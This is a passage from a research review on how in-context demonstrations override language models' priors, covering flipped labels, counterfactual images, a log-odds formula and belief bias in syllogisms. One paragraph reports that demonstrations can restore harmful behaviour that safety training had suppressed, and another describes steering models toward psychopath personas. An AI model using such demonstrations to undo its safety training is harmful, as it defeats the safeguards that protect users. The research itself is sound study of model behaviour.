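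For large models, the change may even work against the rationale. Repetitive Algebra offers two numbers as options, and a model can pick the right one without calculating it exactly. When it writes out the steps, it can make a mistake and get a number that is not among the options. This may explain some of the losses on Repetitive Algebra and Sig Figs.

Free writing could also account for part of the gain by moving the answer away from the memorised quote, whatever the rationale says. In Memo Trap, the option method measures how likely "fonder" is directly after "Absence makes the heart grow", where the quote has the most influence. After a rationale, the answer follows "So the answer is", and the famous words are further back. An answer-only demonstration followed by a freely written answer would have helped to separate these effects, but the study did not include one. Scoring alone is unlikely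 to explain the large gains, such as the rise from 0.2% to 52.2% on Pattern Matching Suppression, but it makes their exact size uncertain.

### Demonstrations written by people who knew the trap

Someone who knew the trap wrote each fixed demonstration for its task. In the rationale for the 998+109 puzzle, the writer explicitly states that there is no need to add. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Most users don't write demonstrations, and a user who doesn't know that a question has a misleading default can't write one that warns against it. Even the varying demonstrations came from a dataset that contained only trap questions with correct answers.

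Hindsight Neglect shows what correct examples do when they miss the trap. The model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision. The prompt contains ten solved cases, and in each of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The expected value is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70

so the bet was a mistake. All ten examples also fit the simpler rule that a bet was right if it won, and that rule gives the wrong answer here. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 44.8% on this task. An added answer-only demonstration, in which the two rules disagree, raised this to 61.3%, and a rationale raised it to 90.8%.

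McKenzie and colleagues also tested models from Anthropic and DeepMind with up to 72 answer-only demonstrations. The scaling trends improved on most tasks, including Pattern Matching Suppression and Modus Tollens. But the trend was still unfavourable for Redefine on DeepMind's Gopher and for Memo Trap on Anthropic's models, and demonstrations made every model worse at Sig Figs.

### How newer models handle the same traps

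The PaLM results date from 2022, and the best current models no longer need a demonstration for most of these tasks. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports results on 1,244 items from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which matches the size of the Redefine set. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated redefinition on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, compared with 44.1% for the largest PaLM. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a recent model, followed it on only 63.0%.

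Three reasoning models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, also did well. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave them nine of the prize tasks with different limits on how long they could reason, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. All three stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most models were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On most tasks, accuracy held steady or rose with more reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap when it reasoned than when it answered directly.

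Memo Trap has been one of the more persistently difficult tasks. In 2023, GPT-4 scored below chance on it and below every GPT-3 model. In *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), a method that adjusts the model's word probabilities towards the requested ending raised accuracy by 6.0 points, so the model had not solved the task on its own.

Strong models still fail on new questions of this kind. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) tested three models on only seven questions that override a familiar definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each missed one (85.7% correct), and Gemini 3 Pro missed two (71.4%). *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides better evidence. It changed one condition in a calculation problem so that the standard method no longer applied, and calculated in advance what that method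 would give. Several models returned exactly those numbers. The default in these cases is a method that is nearly always right, which is probably why models that handle a redefined π without trouble still use it.

### Images that contradict what a model expects

Misleading defaults also affect vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When shown a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has, such a model often answers 2. It may be unable to count the legs, or it may be relying on what it learned about peacocks in training. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to distinguish between these explanations.

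They describe the effect of demonstrations as a choice between methods. Write q for the question with its image, X for the demonstrations and s for a method, such as recalling a fact about the animal or counting what is visible. Then

P(a | q, X) = Σₛ P(s | q, X) · P(a | q, s)

The demonstrations affect which method the model uses, but not how well each method works. For an ordinary peacock, recalling the usual number of legs and counting the legs in the image both give 2, so switching from recall to counting changes little. For the three-legged peacock, the same switch corrects a wrong answer. If this account is correct, demonstrations should help mainly on images that contradict expectations. If they only taught the answer format, they should help equally on both kinds of image.

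The test's five tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. The test used 650 ordinary images and 510 counterfactual ones, such as a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign. The researchers made or remade both kinds with Gemini so the counterfactual images would not stand out as artificial. Two people who did not know the intended answer had to agree on it before an image went into the set.

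Each demonstration had an image, a question and a short answer, with no reasoning. The researchers mixed ordinary and counterfactual examples and balanced the answers so that a model could not gain by favouring a common answer. They averaged the results over ten sets of demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models.

| Model | Counterfactual, no demonstrations | Counterfactual, 16 demonstrations | Ordinary, no demonstrations | Ordinary, 16 demonstrations |
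|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60.9 | 76.0 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 67.1 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 87.5 |

The largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on counterfactual images. Models of roughly 30 billion parameters from three other families also improved overall.

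Accuracy on ordinary images was already high, which limited how much it could rise, but Qwen3-VL 32B did not improve there even though it had room to gain 13 points. On the colour task, its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on counterfactual images and fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones. The demonstrations seem to have made the model rely less on its learned priors even where they were correct.

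The evidence is weaker for the direction task. All its counterfactual images showed objects facing up or down, and none of its ordinary images did. The demonstrations always included some objects facing up or down, so they may have produced part of the gain by making the model more likely to give those answers.

In further tests on leg counting, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 32.1% without demonstrations and 54.4% with 16 of them. When the researchers replaced the images in the demonstrations with blank ones, accuracy fell to 28.4%, so a longer prompt in the right format was not enough. Demonstrations of counting plain shapes, which involved no animals and no expectation to overcome, raised accuracy to 43.5%, about half of the full gain. Demonstrations about the colours of animals raised it to only 34.6%. The demonstrations therefore helped mostly by showing the model the right operation, which fits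 the account that they influence which method it chooses.

Demonstrations also raised accuracy when the prompt stated the default directly. With a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question, accuracy was 28.9% without demonstrations and 51.0% with 16.

Wang and colleagues then used tools that translate the models' internal representation of each image region into words. Some regions stood for "peacock" and others for "legs". With demonstrations, the models attended less to the "peacock" regions and more to the "legs" regions. To test whether this mattered, the researchers stopped Qwen3-VL 32B from attending to the regions that stood for the animal while it answered. Without any demonstrations, this raised its counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of random regions lowered it to 28.2%. Recognising the animal therefore caused some of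 the errors.

A thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, made little difference. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL did about as well as the standard version at both 4 and 32 billion parameters. Thinking helped the small version of Gemma-4 but did not consistently help the 31-billion-parameter one. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, which may have been too few for longer reasoning. The demonstrations still contained no rationale, so the study leaves open whether examples that describe how to inspect the image would work better than answers alone.

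Demonstrations did not reliably help when the counting itself was difficult. A separate test used images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which, unlike pictures of animals, created no expectation about the count. The effect of demonstrations varied from one number to the next, and with 10 or 15 shapes the model did worse than without them.

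## How many demonstrations it takes to outweigh a prior

One demonstration was enough to change PaLM's answers on several of the prize tasks. Other priors outweigh a handful of demonstrations, and it takes dozens to change the model's answers. Researchers often measure this with flipped labels, where they systematically swap the answers in the demonstrations. In a prompt for sorting film reviews, for example, they label every favourable review "negative" and every hostile one "positive". When the model labels a new review, its prior favours the true label and the demonstrations favour the opposite.

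### Flipped labels and model size

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on five model families released between 2020 and 2022, using two-label tasks with 16 demonstrations of each label in the prompt. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows flipped demonstrations gets a low score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when every label was flipped. PaLM's score fell as low as 31%, while the scores of small models barely changed.

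Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger. But they counted even the largest GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, as a small model, because its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing when the demonstrations' labels were flipped. Their classification of models as small or large therefore depended partly on the result. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 16 demonstrations and more test questions. Larger models again followed flipped labels more readily, in both base and chat versions.

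Training also affects whether demonstrations outweigh a prior. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version of PaLM, never scored below chance, even when all the labels were flipped. Yet it did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no prior connection to the task, leading by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. Instruction training had apparently made the model better at learning from demonstrations but also strengthened its prior about what ordinary labels mean. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), researchers trained models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. The models regained the ability to follow flipped labels, although their training had included none.

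The prior can still affect a model that scores low against the true labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, recorded label probabilities as well as the final choice for every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. They tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Many, including small ones, learned the flipped labels better than chance, but they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and beyond some point more demonstrations stopped helping.

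Kossen and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the options. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised the entropy by 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 and by 0.17 for the 70-billion one. On news topics the increases were 0.75 and 1.00, so the larger model did not always come closer to overriding its prior completely. An instruction explaining the flip helped with few demonstrations but not with many. They concluded that the prior has a permanent effect, but they could only test prompts up to the length these models accepted, so longer prompts might still bring further change.

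The models learned ordinary labels fastest, neutral labels such as A and B more slowly, and flipped labels slowest. We would expect this order if demonstrations have to make up for whatever the prior lacks. With neutral labels, it made no difference which letter stood for "positive".

In at least one recent test, models given demonstrations only in the prompt did badly, and models fine-tuned on such examples did much better. The task, from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), was to say whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped.

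### A claim that small models cannot flip

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, November 2025) argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels from a few demonstrations. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across eight models and eight tasks. However, under the paper's formal definition, an answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. These labels are always different, so the rate would be zero for any model, including one that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

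Krishna Kumar's other measurements are more informative. The table gives results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last three columns show the model's answers after eight flipped demonstrations, and "neither" covers tasks with more than two labels.

| Task | True label, no demonstrations | True label | Flipped label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 | – |
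| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | – |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2 | 44.7 | 55.3 | – |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4 | 53.7 | 46.3 | – |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 71.6 | 28.4 | – |
| Logical relations (MNLI) | 60.9 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Logical relations (SNLI) | 60.2 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

On film reviews, eight demonstrations lowered the model's share of true labels from about 90% to slightly under half, while a single demonstration lowered it by only 5 to 10 points. This shows that the prior no longer decided the answer, but not that the model had learned the new rule, since guessing would also score about half. The experiment didn't test whether more demonstrations would complete the flip. The model was further from flipping on the tasks with three or four labels, where the new rule is more complicated than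 a swap.

Even small models respond to flipped labels, contrary to the view that they ignore them. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, gave seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters between 4 and 32 flipped demonstrations and scored their answers against the flipped labels. All seven scored higher than they did without demonstrations, and most of them gained more as the number of demonstrations rose. These gains don't establish that the models override their priors in most cases, because a model that starts out giving true labels scores so low on this measure that it can improve just by becoming unsure which label to give.

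### From four demonstrations to forty

Flipped-label studies mostly use answer-only demonstrations. Yang and colleagues, whose corrupted demonstrations were discussed earlier, tested whether written reasoning in the demonstrations can override a prior. They first placed reasoned demonstrations on unrelated topics, such as sport or coin flips, before GSM8K word problems. The models still wrote mathematical rationales about the problem, but they copied the demonstrations' style, using more connecting words such as "so" and "therefore" and fewer verbs than with zero-shot chain of thought. Some of these unrelated prompts raised accuracy almost as much as proper mathematical demonstrations.

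In the 2022 ablation study, by contrast, off-topic rationales led the model to write about cats and buses, probably because each rationale ignored the question above it. In Yang and colleagues' prompts, every rationale dealt with its own question, so the pattern for the model to imitate was reasoning about the question asked.

The corrupted demonstrations matched the task. Yang and colleagues falsified the answers by swapping "yes" and "no" on the coin task and putting in random numbers on GSM8K and random dates on the date problems. They falsified the steps by swapping plus with minus and multiplication with division on GSM8K, moving dates by 30 days on the date problems, and changing "flipped" to "not flipped" on the coin task.

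Neither kind of corruption made much difference with four or five demonstrations. Performance on GSM8K and the date problems fell gradually as the number rose to 40, by which point it had dropped by about half. On the coin task, an 8-billion-parameter model began to reverse its own answers after seeing enough demonstrations with swapped answers. Yang and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the claim that small models cannot flip labels.

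The losses on GSM8K and the date problems are harder to interpret. Random numbers follow no rule, so a model can't learn a method from them. It can only learn that the final answer need not match the steps, or become less sure of what to write. In one example, the probabilities of the words the model chose fluctuated more after corrupted demonstrations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had detected the errors, but the probabilities may also have fluctuated because text that contradicts itself is harder to continue.

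These results limit the earlier finding that valid steps hardly matter. The 2022 study used four or eight demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues also saw little harm at that number. The invalid steps may have had an effect even then, but one too small to overcome the models' tendency to do arithmetic correctly until there were dozens of them. Errors that agree with the prior need far less support from the prompt than errors that go against it. Zhou and colleagues seriously harmed performance in base nine with only three demonstrations, whose inaccurate steps were base-ten sums that the models already favoured.

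The short and long prompts differed in the source of their demonstrations as well as the number. The short prompts used a small set from earlier research, and GPT-4 wrote the 40 added to the long ones. The tests also covered only a few datasets.

Yang and colleagues gave ordinary models long rationales written by reasoning models, and the ordinary models began to reason at length too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally used 114 tokens per GSM8K problem and answered 77.0% correctly. One set of long demonstrations raised this to 377 tokens and 82.5%, while another raised the length to 702 tokens but lowered accuracy to 62.0%. Demonstrations can override a model's tendency to answer briefly even when longer reasoning makes it less accurate.

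### A formula for the crossing point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula that relates the number of demonstrations to the chance of an override. Let c be the behaviour in the demonstrations, such as using flipped labels, and let c′ be the default behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c after a set of demonstrations X:

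p(c | X) / p(c′ | X) = [p(c) / p(c′)] · [p(X | c) / p(X | c′)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The first part of the sum, b, is the log-odds before any demonstration, and it is negative when the prior opposes the demonstrated behaviour. The second part is the evidence from the demonstrations.

For an ideal learner, equally informative demonstrations would each add the same amount, so the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier studies found that language models gain less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth demonstration adds A/n^α, where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. The total over N demonstrations is approximately

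A · (1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ [A / (1 − α)] · N^(1−α)

Writing γ for A/(1 − α) gives

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The standard logistic function converts log-odds into a probability:

P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + γN^(1−α)))

(Some equations in the original have the opposite signs, because they use a mirrored form of this function.) The probability passes 50% when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

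N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The table uses invented values to compare a strong prior (b = −6) with a weaker one (b = −3). In both cases, γ = 1.2 and α = 0.5, so the evidence is 1.2 times the square root of N.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds, b = −6 | Override, b = −6 | Log-odds, b = −3 | Override, b = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| 4 | −3.6 | 2.7% | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 | −1.2 | 23% | 1.8 | 86% |
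| 25 | 0.0 | 50% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 36 | 1.2 | 77% | 4.2 | 99% |
| 64 | 3.6 | 97% | 6.6 | 99.9% |

With the strong prior, the log-odds of an override rise by 2.4 in each step from 4 to 16, 16 to 36 and 36 to 64 demonstrations. The probability of an override rises by about 20, 54 and 20 points respectively. The evidence builds up smoothly, but the behaviour changes rather suddenly around N* = 25. An experimenter who stopped at four demonstrations would probably conclude that demonstrations had no effect.

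Halving b from −6 to −3 reduces N* from 25 to about 6. When α is 0.5, the exponent in the formula for N* is 2, so a prior half as strong needs a quarter as many demonstrations. N* is also very sensitive to α, so two models with the same prior could need very different numbers of demonstrations. With b = −6 and the same γ, N* would be 5 if every demonstration counted equally (α = 0) and about 214 if α were 0.7.

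### How well the formula fits

Most of Bigelow and colleagues' evidence comes from questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The demonstrations answer as a certain persona would, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The researchers gave the model up to 128 demonstrations and measured the probability that its own "yes" or "no" matched the persona. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state to make a behaviour more or less likely. In the formula, steering with strength m adds a term a·m to the log-odds, where a is another constant. This should shift the whole curve towards fewer or more demonstrations.

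It did so in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with an average correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 between predicted and measured probabilities in each model. The steering results suggest that b acts like a separate starting point. The pattern held only for moderate steering, and with very strong steering the answers moved to chance level.

Another test of the formula used sentences from financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" permuted in the demonstrations, and gave a correlation of 0.96. The model needed many more demonstrations for this task than for the personas. Llama-3.1-70B, however, began to match the personas after only a few, which agrees with the finding that larger models override their priors more readily.

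These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers fitted the formula to each dataset separately, then predicted results at steering strengths they had left out. They did not predict N* for a task without using data from that task. They also fitted averages over many questions, and an average can change smoothly even if individual questions switch abruptly at different points.

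A curve with this shape does not require Bayesian updating. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian formula with three others on small models trained on artificial text. All four fit about equally well, with typical errors between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average probability. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest best, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the next best. But in this formula each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, whereas Bigelow and colleagues assume that later ones add less. Both kinds of curve fit well, so a good fit doesn't show how the evidence accumulates.

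Arora and colleagues also used their formula to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but demonstrations could bring the behaviour back as easily as before. In Bigelow and colleagues' notation, the training lowered b and left γ unchanged. Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels may have a similar explanation.

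All the curves from large models describe short answers, whose probability researchers can measure directly, so extending them to written reasoning is an inference. Yang and colleagues found little effect at five demonstrations and a large one at 40, which roughly matches the shape of the curves, but they did not fit this formula to their results. A rationale probably provides more evidence than an answer, because it can name the method. With N = 1 the formula reduces to b + γ, so one demonstration reaches 50% only if γ is as large as the prior. On Pattern Matching Suppression, the single handwritten demonstration changed the largest PaLM's answers only when it included a rationale, which could reflect a much larger γ. But a chain of thought contains many choices, and the formula describes only one choice between two behaviours.

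### Tests of exact Bayesian updating

A good fit doesn't test every condition that a Bayesian learner must meet. Suppose a prompt lists 50 flips of a biased coin. A model could give the probability of heads for flip 51 immediately, or it could first generate flips 51 to 149 itself and then give the probability for flip 150. The generated flips contain no new information, so the two probabilities should be equal when averaged over many runs. This is the martingale property, and a learner that ignores the order of the flips must satisfy it to be Bayesian.

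Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 for Bayesian behavior. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 invented ones, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 invented flips, failures were more common. When the data were numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words.

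The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than those over short ones, because small errors add up. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model has probability p of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.01, this is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Their data were also artificial, and the models they tested are now old. Still, the bell-curve failures occurred over short sequences and are hard to reconcile with exact updating.

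In a prompt with mixed demonstrations, the outcome depends on their order as well as their number. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels in three arrangements: ordinary first, flipped first, or alternating. By the end of the prompt, the models' predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. This rules out a learner that assumes one fixed rule throughout the prompt, because its final predictions wouldn't depend on order. It doesn't rule out every Bayesian account, since a Bayesian learner that expected the rule to change would also give recent examples more weight.

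### Belief or copying

The word "belief" in these accounts suggests that the model works out which rule produced the demonstrations, but it might instead be copying from them. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it. More demonstrations give these circuits more to copy from, so copying could also produce a curve that rises with N.

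Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two in Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged 16 unrelated words in either a four-by-four grid with 24 connections or a ring with 16, and wrote prompts that moved at random between neighbouring words. The model had to name a valid neighbour of the last word. The researchers fitted the same log-odds formula, with a floor and a ceiling added, and let b depend on the pattern's complexity. The model needed more text to settle on the grid than on the ring. They read this as a prior against complexity, which simple copying should not produce.

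When a prompt mixed the two patterns equally, the model's internal states contained a separate map of each. The researchers argue that copying alone would have blended them. The numerical measure of this structure gave a less clear result. It should fall as neighbouring words move closer together inside the model, but for the ring it rose from 0.785 with little text to 0.828 with a lot, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

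They then took the model's internal state at the last word of a prompt from one pattern and put it into a prompt from the other. In the late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for the first pattern. It also raised the probability of connections that were absent from the receiving prompt, but these had probably appeared in the source prompt, so the state could have carried copied information. A single steering vector for "grid rather than ring" recovered about 45% of the difference, while random vectors had almost no effect.

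Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers structure and copies at the same time. That seems reasonable, though their task, unlike flipped-label tasks, has no familiar answer for the prompt to overcome. The mechanism may not matter much for predicting when an override will occur, since N* describes the behaviour whether the model infers or copies. It matters more for new questions, because a model that has inferred the rule should apply it to cases unlike any of the demonstrations.

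### When the demonstrations contain several steps

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, extend the theory to demonstrations with a chain of thought. They treat each reasoning step as a small task of its own and prove an upper bound on the total error:

error ≤ sum over steps k of O(exp(Lₖ²)) · (largest error on familiar prompts at step k)

Lₖ measures how sharply the error can change when the prompt changes slightly. It is large when the demonstrations fit more than one task. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could mean capitals or largest cities, which differ for the United States. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" fits only largest cities. According to the bound, demonstrations with reasoning help most when every step is familiar to the model and clear from the examples. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't give the number of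 demonstrations a task needs.

The clarity of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Tong and colleagues asked models to name a sport associated with a country. One set of demonstrations paired each country with a distinctive sport, while the other used pairings that several rules could explain. With eight demonstrations, Qwen-235B scored 60.2% with the distinctive set and 20.2% with the ambiguous one. The gap generally widened as they added demonstrations. In the log-odds formula, ambiguous demonstrations would have a small γ because they fit both rules almost equally well.

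A second theorem covers demonstrations that contradict an instruction. If the demonstrations all follow one identifiable rule, the instruction's influence shrinks at least as fast as β·e^(−κN), where N is the number of demonstrations and β and κ are positive constants. This holds even when the instruction is wrong, as long as it is consistently wrong. The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor, so this exponential decay corresponds to log-odds that grow in proportion to N. If later demonstrations add less, as Bigelow and colleagues assume, a real model will need more of them than the theorem implies. In the worked example above, the difference was between 5 demonstrations and 25.

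To test the theorem, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B sums written with a multiplication sign, such as 4 × 5 → 9, and measured how strongly the sign affected the model's output with 1 to 50 demonstrations. The effect was large at first, reflecting the prior that × means multiplication, then declined as repeated, consistent demonstrations weakened that prior. When the demonstrations used various wrong signs at random, the effect grew with their number.

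Additional demonstrations can also lower accuracy if they show steps that the model can't carry out. Tong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to add six-digit numbers and then gave it seven-digit sums. One set of demonstrations broke the problem into parts the model had mastered. To add 3456789 and 1234567, the model can add the first six digits of each number (345678 + 123456 = 469134), multiply by ten to get 4691340, and then add 9 + 7 = 16 to reach 4691356. These demonstrations raised accuracy substantially. The other set used steps that still required seven-digit addition. The model did worse with these than with no reasoning at all, and its accuracy fell further as the number of demonstrations rose to five. Tong and colleagues had also trained the model on 500,000 examples of the first method, so the second set both required harder steps and conflicted with the model's training.

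## Demonstrations and premises the model believes to be false

Flipped labels conflict with a model's prior about what words mean. An argument can also conflict with what a model has learned about the world, and the model then has to judge the logic regardless of what it believes. Researchers mostly test this with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if the premises are actually false.

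| Argument | Logic | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. | Valid | Unbelievable |
| All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | Invalid | Believable |

The first argument is valid because whales would have to walk if all mammals did. The second is invalid because other things besides flowers need water. By the same reasoning, mice would be insects, since all insects need oxygen and so do mice. People tend to reject arguments like the first and accept arguments like the second. Psychologists call this belief bias, and researchers who study language models often call it a content effect.

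Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, measure it as a difference:

belief bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

Logic and belief agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid one has an unbelievable conclusion. They conflict in both arguments above. A model that judges 95% of arguments correctly when logic and belief agree, and 75% when they conflict, has a belief bias of 20 points.

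### Nonsense examples on Chinchilla

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Without demonstrations, the model called most syllogisms with believable conclusions valid, whether or not they were, and strongly favoured "invalid" when the conclusion was unbelievable. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people likewise accepted about 90% of arguments with believable conclusions.

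The bias depended on how the researchers asked the question. When Chinchilla had to pick the valid conclusion from a list of all possible ones, it was right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability made little difference. The model could evidently do much of the logic, but when it had to judge a single argument, its answers depended mostly on whether the conclusion was believable.

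The demonstrations gave answers without reasoning and used invented words, as in "kleegs are smaller than feps", so the model could have no beliefs about the statements. They worked well on one-step inferences, such as concluding from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller than puddles. Five demonstrations brought Chinchilla close to perfect accuracy on both believable and unbelievable statements, though a 7-billion-parameter version remained biased. On syllogisms, the demonstrations reduced the bias, but much of it remained. Demonstrations with real words helped about as much.

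Demonstrations helped least on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are D and 7, because only they could break the rule. Chinchilla did much better when the rule described a realistic situation, such as travellers who must show a passport to leave the country. Realistic demonstrations helped more than nonsense ones, but accuracy on abstract rules stayed low with either. When the rule said that travellers must show a driving licence instead, the model often picked the card that would have been right for passports. Five demonstrations with similarly odd rules reduced the errors but did not change their pattern.

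These results fit the account from the peacock experiments, in which demonstrations affect which method a model uses but not how well it carries that method out. Nonsense words lead the model to ignore content, which is enough for a one-step inference, but on a syllogism or a Wason puzzle the model still has to get the logic right.

### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, used LLaMA-3 8B and Pythia-1.4B to compare demonstrations with zero-shot chain of thought and with fine-tuning. Each question gave two premises and nine answer options in random order, one of which was "Nothing follows".

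The prompts with demonstrations contained five solved syllogisms that used invented words and had no rationales. In one version, all five had the same logical form as the question, and in the other they had different forms. The fine-tuning data also used invented words. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the gap is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model | Method | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Gap | Nothing follows |
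|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | Zero-shot chain of thought | 70.7 | 52.6 | 18.1 | 0.8 |
| | Demonstrations, different form | 67.5 | 63.0 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| | Demonstrations, same form | 77.2 | 73.1 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 94.9 | 99.4 | −4.4 | 97.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Zero-shot chain of thought | 31.1 | 33.0 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| | Demonstrations, different form | 37.4 | 32.7 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| | Demonstrations, same form | 43.1 | 36.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
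| | Fine-tuning | 91.5 | 90.7 | 0.7 | 94.0 |

Higher accuracy did not always come with less bias. For LLaMA, demonstrations of a different form slightly lowered accuracy on believable conclusions and raised it by 10 points on unbelievable ones, which narrowed the gap between the two. For Pythia, both kinds of demonstration raised accuracy more on believable conclusions than on unbelievable ones, which created a gap where there had been none.

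LLaMA's improvement is also less certain than it appears in the table. The models could write two or three conclusions, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. When only the first conclusion in each setting's best run is counted, the gap is 6.7 points with zero-shot chain of thought, 7.4 with demonstrations of a different form and 2.2 with demonstrations of the same form. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that when the correct conclusion was unbelievable, LLaMA wrote a believable one 22% of the time with zero-shot chain of thought, 39% with demonstrations of a different form and 23% with demonstrations of the same form. They concluded that only fine-tuning overcame the bias.

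The last column of the table shows a different prior, a bias against answering "Nothing follows". On questions with no valid conclusion, LLaMA gave this correct answer only 1.4% of the time, even though it was the answer in all five same-form demonstrations. Its errors suggest that it was matching words in the premises. The atmosphere heuristic from psychology predicts that people draw an "all" conclusion from two "all" premises, and a "some" conclusion when a premise contains "some". The share of LLaMA's mistakes on these questions that the heuristic predicted fell from 83% with zero-shot chain of thought to 48% with same-form demonstrations.

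### Fourteen models from 2024 and 2025

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and found an average belief bias of 10.8 points. Scores ranged from 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B to about 1 for the best models, and two models had negative scores. Part of this range comes from how they grouped the arguments.

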